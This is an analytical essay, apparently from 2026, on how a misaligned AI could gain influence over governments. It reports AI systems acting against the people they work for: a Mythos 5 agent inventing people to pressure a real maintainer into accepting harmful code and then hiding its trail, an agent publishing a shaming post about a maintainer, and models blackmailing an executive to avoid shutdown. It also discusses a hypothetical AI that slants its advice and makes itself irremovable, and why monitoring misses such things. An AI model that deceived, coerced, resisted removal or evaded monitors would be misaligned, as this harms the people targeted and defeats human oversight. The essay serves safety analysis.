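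A misaligned AI would presumably write better reasons and leave a cleaner record. Losing in court might also matter little to its aims, since the ruling came about a year after the cancellations. For the government, though, the legal risk extends to ordinary rules. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI played a part, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). American law requires an agency to show that it reached its decision through reasoning, and citing a software suggestion does little to show that.

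### AI in the hands of litigants

Lawyers have adopted AI faster than their firms have learned to supervise it. In a 2026 survey of 1,300 legal professionals cited by Gulf News, 69% used general-purpose AI, up from 31%, while 43% of firms had no plans for a policy on it. The best-known consequence is invented citations. In 2023 it was world news when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. By 25 July 2026, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,809 court decisions involving hallucinated material. One case in Oregon led to sanctions of roughly $110,000.

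The database counts decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI gets a citation wrong or how many extra cases have reached court because of AI. Better models and automatic citation checks should make citation errors rarer.

Many of the listed cases involve people who had no lawyer. Without AI, they would have had to write their own filings from scratch or give up. This helps people with a sound claim who could never afford to bring it. But courts also have to deal with weak claims, which take longer to recognise in fluent legal English than in a rambling letter. Judges don't have more time to read filings just because they have become easier to write.

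An AI that wanted to use the courts would need a human or a company to sue in its place, and in an American federal court that plaintiff has to show an injury of its own. OpenBrain could easily show one if the government ordered it to switch off Agent-4. It could ask a judge to suspend the order the same day, with a better brief than any law firm could write overnight. The judge might refuse, but litigation still seems better suited to stopping a government from acting than to making it act, and it would help the AI most when the AI wants delay.

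### Cheap objections

When a federal agency considers buying something, it often asks companies what they could offer. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that AI-generated answers to these inquiries have inundated agencies. The Transportation Department, which planned to use AI to write rules in 20 minutes, is among them, and one of its officials described a government-wide effort to deal with the answers. Some of the staff time that AI frees in one office therefore goes into reading AI text in another.

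Planning is especially exposed to AI-drafted objections because the law invites neighbours to object. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that automatically sends a resident's objection to every project under review. In November 2025, the *Guardian* described a more careful product, Objector. For £45, it searches a planning application for grounds for objection that planning policy recognises, ranks them by likely impact and drafts the letter. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that he had seen AI-written objections citing earlier decisions that did not exist. Council staff have to check such citations.

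In many English councils, a certain number of objections moves an application from a planning officer to a committee of elected councillors, so numbers alone can slow a decision. In American rulemaking, an agency may treat a thousand identical comments as one, but it must answer every significant point, and a court may send the rule back if it misses one. A hundred AI-written comments that each raise a different technical problem could therefore make more work for an agency than the mass emails in the South Coast air quality case did, if the problems are real enough to need an answer.

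Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind California's new law on AI impersonation, told Planning Magazine that public participation has always relied on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". Officials could treat a letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it. If letters take no effort to write, officials have to find out what people want in some other way, and the replacements he and others are considering, such as identity checks, also take effort.

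### Which effect wins at which stage

AI almost certainly saves time overall in research and drafting, but it could make legal review either slower or faster. If officials check the drafts properly, review becomes the new bottleneck, and the Transportation Department's shortage of lawyers will matter more than its supply of drafts. If they trust the output and approve it with little scrutiny, review takes almost no time but no longer protects anyone. This change would help a misaligned AI the most, and it depends more on officials' habits than on the AI's prose. Negotiation and adoption stay about as slow as before.

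At the challenge stage, AI drafting probably adds more friction than it removes, at least for now, because opponents need only one good objection while the agency has to deal with all of them. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and no count of objections or lawsuits establishes how large the effect is. The effect could also shrink. HUD's slides and Bradbury's remarks both describe AI that sorts comments for the agency, so AI may end up reading most of the AI-written comments. Courts can't adapt this way as easily as long as judges insist on reading the cases themselves.

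Drafting would thus help Agent-5 most where the people in charge already want to approve something and outsiders have little chance to object. The special economic zones in AI 2027 fit that description once both governments have agreed to waive the usual rules, and thousands of permits and contracts would still need writing. Drafting would have been little use to Agent-4 in October 2027, when it needed six votes on the Oversight Committee.

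## Could an AI adviser become too useful for a government to remove?

Officials are most likely to approve an AI's drafts with little scrutiny when the AI is usually right and they can no longer easily work without it. An AI that had become this indispensable would hardly need to persuade anyone.

### How usefulness turns into influence

Dependence on an AI adviser starts with competition between officials. A senator whose AI prepares every hearing overnight will ask better questions than a colleague who relies on a small, tired staff. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it, and others dismiss the refusers as luddites or dinosaurs. Adoption spreads without anyone having to campaign for the AI, because the holdouts can see that its users are winning.

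Officials then stop asking for a second opinion, and the office stops replacing analysts who leave. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, examine what might happen if AI matched people at every kind of decision. They describe AI taking over decisions that the law now leaves to an official's judgement, and agencies restructuring to suit such systems. An agency that had done this would have to rebuild its old way of working before it could switch the AI off without loss.

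An AI adviser can influence a government through the options it offers and the way it words its advice. Suppose a minister asks how the government should inspect data centres. The AI offers three options, all lawful and accurately described, but leaves out surprise inspections, which would hinder its own plans most. The minister then chooses freely among the three. In AI 2027, a few people notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for actions against its interests, but their evidence is circumstantial and everyone else ignores them. Stronger evidence would be hard to get, since a human adviser might also have left out surprise inspections.

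For officials in the scenario, losing Agent-5 would be like losing a laptop "plus being abandoned by your best friend". Buying a replacement would make up for only the first loss. OpenAI met this kind of attachment in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had lost a companion, and within days the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months later. The users won this delay with no power over anything but their subscriptions.

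### How quickly would officials come to depend on it?

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI adviser becomes too useful for the government to remove within a few months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads far more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most of these tools still used decades-old statistical methods and a few hand-picked variables. They think safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave outside tests. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own testing, but in hospitals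 it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration make this caution a legal requirement. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers had to show that each stage was safe before moving to the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures used to show that AI is spreading at record speed. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

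Organisational habits can stop a department from acting on even a correct answer. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a fraud-detection system. The system flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that these did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for following up the flags.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they are looking at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type in the treatment plan. The project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and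 another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypasses institutions, and some breaks company policy.

The AI Futures Project also gives examples from government. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than the late 2026 date in the project's scenario. When President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, the rates made little mathematical sense but matched the method that four popular chatbots suggested when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denies that AI set the rates. The project also says its story requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. It accepts that other groups will lag for years and thinks they will matter less than the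 politicians above them.

Each side describes a different kind of use. Informal consultation has clearly spread fast, and if the tariff story is true, a single session could shape a major policy before anyone depended on AI. But surveys of how many people use AI don't measure what would go wrong if they lost it. An official who consults a chatbot in a browser can easily switch to a competitor's. AI built into classified systems, with its own procedures and security approvals, is much harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of adoption to be slow, so an AI that wanted to become irremovable would have to wait for it, unless personal attachment made the AI irremovable first.

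Both kinds exist in the American military. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) spoke to officials who use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for commercial AI models. One had told his team not to bring him any work they hadn't put through AI at least once. For another, work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. He couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the AI to his inbox. This much friction remained even though the Pentagon had been paying for frontier AI for over a year.

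### Would officials notice slanted advice?

Psychologists were measuring over-reliance on automated advice long before chatbots existed. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, these students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed the mistake.

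Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a more reassuring result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the Netherlands had just had a scandal over the authorities' use of an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate for benefit fraud. Even if officials trusted a misaligned adviser only as much as a human expert, it would still have plenty of influence.

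Slanted advice is harder to catch than a wrong instrument reading. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side, and most didn't notice the slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had people consult a chatbot while dividing a city's budget among public services. The participants' choices moved towards the chatbot's political bias, even when it was the opposite of their own.

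All of these experiments were short, with nothing at stake. A real minister has civil servants who know the subject and might ask why an option is missing. But that protection weakens as the AI takes over the civil servants' work, and a long run of good advice would probably make people check it less. None of the experiments followed an official who had relied on one adviser for months.

### The order to remove Claude

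In February 2026 the US government set out to remove Claude, an AI its military already relied on. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the only model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

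On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The government had been slow to give up Claude, and the Pentagon had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude's use. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was on the phone offering the company a deal when Hegseth announced the blacklisting.

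The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists".

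Many of the people who used Claude didn't want to lose it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some were delaying the change and others were preparing to switch back once the dispute ended. In some offices, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Still, one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some outside firms moved much faster. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

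Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months before. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources contradicted part of Michael's account, saying that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

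The Pentagon may not have fully removed Claude. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered that it did not use it for "war activities", for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer does not rule out other uses, though Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reprints the exchange, is a weak source.

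### What the courts and the competitors did

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August, when she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other law while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in the military's choice of AI during a war. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

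The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon could exclude Claude because it reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation, even though the judges did not think Anthropic meant any harm. Claude had already declined to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. If the ruling stands, an official who suspected an AI of misalignment would not have to prove it before banning the AI from military work. In AI 2027, by contrast, the lack of proof is one of the main arguments for keeping Agent-4. The ruling might not stand, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree to do so.

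The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had alternatives. In the week of Trump's order, xAI became the second company approved for classified work, and OpenAI and Google already had defence contracts, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). People disagree about how good these alternatives were. One contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best and that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Michael later said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's policy, but he also admitted to Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic.

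### Dependence on AI, on a company and on a model

A government can depend on AI without depending on any one AI.

| What the government depends on | What it takes to end the dependence | Who gains a hold over the government |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Going back to doing the work by hand | No particular company or system |
| One supplier | Certifying another company's models and rebuilding the workflows | The company, which can set terms |
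| One model | Giving up something that no other available model can do | The model itself, if it has goals of its own |

The Pentagon depended heavily on AI in general and didn't try to stop. It also depended on one supplier, and ending that dependence took about seven months. It turned out not to depend on Claude itself, at least for most of its work. A misaligned AI gains a secure position only if the government depends on that particular model, because a supplier can retire one model and install another. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team proposes this in the autumn of 2027. The government would keep its supplier, but OpenBrain would shelve Agent-4, bring back the older Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system.

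Agent-5 would be much harder to give up than Claude was. It is far ahead of every other model and is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so going back would mean paying more for worse advice. Officials might treat it as a special case, as they did Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, even while the government was publicly expelling the company. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

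Whether a government can remove an AI adviser depends as much on who gives the order as on how good the substitutes are. At the Pentagon, the people who were attached to Claude obeyed superiors who wanted it gone. In AI 2027, the cabinet members and military leaders are attached to Agent-5. Claude also played no known part in the argument over its removal, whereas Agent-5 would be advising both the officials who wanted to keep it and those who had doubts.

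Replacing a model doesn't help if the old one designed the new one. In the race ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the United States removes Agent-5 from all its chips in 2029, but the replacement, Consensus-1, inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it. A government that wanted a real alternative would need a model that the suspect AI had not built, from a developer whose own models the government had reason to trust.

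If the government in AI 2027 started phasing out Agent-5 in December 2027 and took seven months, as the Pentagon did, it would finish in July 2028, when the AI already has almost complete autonomy. But Hegseth allowed six months so that work could continue during the change. Turning a model off takes much less time. In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the government agree in August 2027 to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Officials who feared the AI itself, rather than its maker's contract terms, could use that system if they were willing to lose the work. They would lose less of it if they already used several companies' models, as Michael now recommends.

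## Have AI systems tried to pressure people without being told to?

Persuasion experiments measure what an AI can do when asked to persuade. They don't show whether an AI would pressure people unasked, as Agent-5 does in the AI 2027 scenario. According to *Investigating models for misalignment*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finding out what models will do when they get the opportunity is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring their abilities. The best evidence so far comes from one of the institute's own tests, which went wrong.

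### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

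*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and its maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to accept. The agent looked up the maintainers, invented several people and used their accounts to press one maintainer to approve its change. When the change was challenged in public, the agent told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

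The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had tried astroturfing on a small scale, inventing colleagues rather than constituents, and an ordinary human check stopped it. The maintainer also had the advantage of defending the status quo.

AISI still thinks that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being alert. An older case, from 2022, supports this. Accounts that were probably fake complained to the tired volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a program on a huge number of computers, until he shared control with a helpful newcomer. Two years later, the newcomer planted malicious code. As far as anyone knows, humans ran the operation, and they got past the maintainer by being patient.

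Nobody had told the Mythos 5 agent to deceive anyone, but nobody had told it not to, because AISI assumed that a model trained to behave well wouldn't need the instruction. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the safeguards used on public models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

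### Did the model know that the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the incident would be stronger evidence that tests can be confusing than that the model was willing to pressure people.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. The researchers gradually added statements to the model's notes saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it carried on the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked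 in 3 of 25 runs.

The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file meant for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although plenty of human programmers use them. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish.

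Agent-5, by contrast, has a long-term plan of its own, but an AI can cause trouble for an institution without one. A company could ask an agent to get a planning application approved, and the agent might invent local supporters because that looked like the quickest way to do its job. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic saying the failures behind the incident are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". That is a reasonable guess, but AISI tested only hacking exercises.

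### How common is it?

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
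| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have delivered one. The attack rates include some attacks that didn't involve trying to influence a human reviewer, so they measure more than pressure on people.

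Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also far more often raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would have in the real world, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

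The choice of scenario may also matter a great deal. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a separate Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two studies counted different things, but a model that scores 0.3% on one test and 30% on another has no single rate of misbehaviour that we could apply to a government office.

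### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An earlier case occurred outside laboratory testing, in February 2026, when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

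Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the project later decided that the change wasn't worth making. But he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. His figure is an impression of comments about himself, not a survey result. Still, an elected official would have more to lose from such a post than a volunteer programmer.

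How much the agent did unprompted is less certain here than in the AISI case, where researchers had complete records. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, but said nothing that would settle the matter.

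That claim comes only from the operator, who has an obvious reason to deny responsibility. 404 Media points out that people have previously posed as autonomous agents on a social network supposedly reserved for AI. The agent's software also includes a personality file, with default instructions to "have opinions" and be resourceful. The version the operator later released added an instruction not to back down when it was right. So even if the operator's account is true, somebody had told the agent to be combative, though not to attack Shambaugh.

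### Blackmail in a fictional company

Unlike these two agents, models in simulations a year earlier threatened people with exposure. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the simulations, in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

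The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and a real inbox rarely contains both a secret and a deadline. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%). This makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting, though a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

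These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Training evidently can remove a behaviour that developers know to look for. But the scenario had become famous by then, and Mythos 5, which came later, still invented people to pressure a maintainer during a long and difficult task of another kind.

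### What developers test for

Developers disagree about whether to count manipulation among the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm would be likely to result. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold.

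*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed public policy, money or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, such as playing on fear or guilt, and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model used these tactics most often when explicitly told to, but using them more often did not consistently make it better at changing beliefs or behaviour. A developer that only counted manipulative messages could therefore miss a model that influenced people by other means, such as leaving an option out of a briefing.

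In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The original 2023 version had tracked it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, and the highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to superpersuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), the safety document published with that model, rates it on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not on persuasion. Limits on campaigning restrain customers and would do little about a model that started lobbying by itself.

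Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that when told to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive other participants in a simulation. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an early version that, while running a simulated business, made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off in order to control the competitor's prices. The competitor was another AI, but an AI adviser could use the same tactic on a government that had come to depend on it.

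### Would a hidden campaign leave traces?

All known cases of pressure on real people were short, clumsy and local. Nobody has found an AI running a sustained political campaign on its own initiative. People who take AI 2027 seriously can answer that a capable system trying to stay hidden would leave less evidence than these agents did.

How the AISI incident was discovered supports them. The agents had been misbehaving for up to three days when AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. The invented people had not set off any alarm at the institute, and an AI that slanted its advice to a minister would produce no unusual traffic for a security team to notice.

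Searching the records afterwards also has limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about break-ins in the material searched. But the first stage of the larger search selected transcripts with signs of internet access, and an AI could pressure a colleague inside a company without leaving such signs. Claude itself then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

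The argument from concealment has a weakness, because finding no evidence of a hidden campaign can't make one more likely. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some AI is running a hidden campaign. If investigators would catch it 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower your estimate to about 2%. If they would catch it only 10% of the time, finding nothing should lower your estimate only to about 9%. If the AI is skilful enough, finding nothing provides almost no reassurance, but anyone who believes that a hidden campaign is under way still needs some other reason for believing it.

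The lack of reported covert campaigns is probably some evidence that today's models aren't running them. The agents that have tried to pressure people left public accounts, posts and edits, and if models get better at this gradually, investigators should find some half-competent campaigns before models can run ones that go undetected. Investigators might not get that warning if models learn to recognise when they are being watched before they learn to manipulate people well, and the AISI results suggest that models are already getting better at recognising it.

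## Which delays would remain if every official were persuaded?

Suppose an AI ran a hidden political campaign and nobody caught it. Every official whose consent it needs now wants what it wants, and it can draft any law, rule or permit in minutes. Getting agreement and doing most of the work would no longer cause much delay. The remaining delays would mainly be time-bound friction, meaning steps that take a fixed amount of time, such as legal waiting periods and construction.

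### What agreement removes

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. For ordinary American laws, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the President. In much of Western Europe, they include every party in a governing coalition. Policy is hardest to change when there are many veto players, they want very different things and each is internally united. Tsebelis counts many veto players in the United States and Italy, and one each in Britain and Greece.

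If every official were persuaded, the veto players, whose agreement is needed to change policy, would agree, and their number would hardly matter. A House, a Senate and a President who all want the same bill will enact it as surely as a single parliament would.

Agreement also gives more power to whoever writes the proposal, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. He argues that agenda setters matter most when the others would accept many alternatives to the present policy, because the agenda setter can then pick its favourite. Officials eager to help an AI company might accept any of a dozen designs for a special economic zone. If the AI did the drafting, it could offer them the one with the weakest inspections.

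Tsebelis's theory predicts which changes can pass, but it doesn't predict how many weeks they take.

### What the American calendar requires

The US Constitution sets no minimum time for passing a law. On 9 March 1933, during a wave of bank failures, Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening. A single senator who objects can delay a bill by several days, because the Senate's rules require a wait before a vote to end debate. This delay would disappear if every senator agreed.

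Federal rules take longer, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to take public comments on a proposal before it issues a final rule. The Act sets no length for the comment period. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

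A second wait begins once the rule is final. It normally lasts 30 days, or 60 for a "major" rule, meaning one with a large economic impact. The longer wait gives Congress time to reject the rule, according to *Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. This wait starts only when the government has published the rule and both chambers have received a paper copy.

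Two 60-day waiting periods add up to about four months. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) cites an earlier GAO finding that making a rule this way takes four years on average, so the waiting periods would account for about a twelfth of the total. The rest is spent doing the work and getting agreement, and this thought experiment assumes the AI can do both.

Many other legal periods are upper limits, so people who agree with each other can act sooner. The White House generally reviews important rules within 90 days, but in 2025 its budget office told reviewers to finish rules that cut regulation within 28 or 14 days, depending on complexity, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). The loser of a federal lawsuit against the government has 60 days to appeal but can appeal the next day. Courts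 can also act quickly. In December 2000 the Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore*, which settled a presidential election, one day after hearing the arguments.

Treaties need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, again with no minimum wait. New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, took ten months from signature in April 2010 to entry into force in February 2011.

A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. The quickest, which lowered the voting age to 18, was ratified 100 days after Congress's final vote in 1971. The most recent, on congressional pay, took 202 years.

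Election dates would delay an AI only where it had failed to persuade the officials in office. Americans elect a President every four years, and the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two. Voters therefore need three elections, over four years, to have a chance to replace every senator. An AI that could not win over a newly elected senator might have to wait almost six years for a replacement. But fixed terms would also protect the officials it had won over if the public turned against them.

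### Britain and the European Union

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can change almost any law, including the electoral calendar. In 2019 the law fixed elections at five-year intervals unless two thirds of MPs voted for an early one. Boris Johnson tried and failed three times to get two thirds. He then proposed a one-off law that needed only a simple majority. Parliament passed it in three days at the end of October, and the country voted on 12 December. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but only when it disagrees with the Commons.

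The European Union is slower. According to Tsebelis, its laws need the agreement of the Council of Ministers, the European Parliament and usually the European Commission. National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a draft. The AI Act took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Most of that time went to negotiation, so universal agreement would have cut it to a few months at most.

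### Amdahl's law

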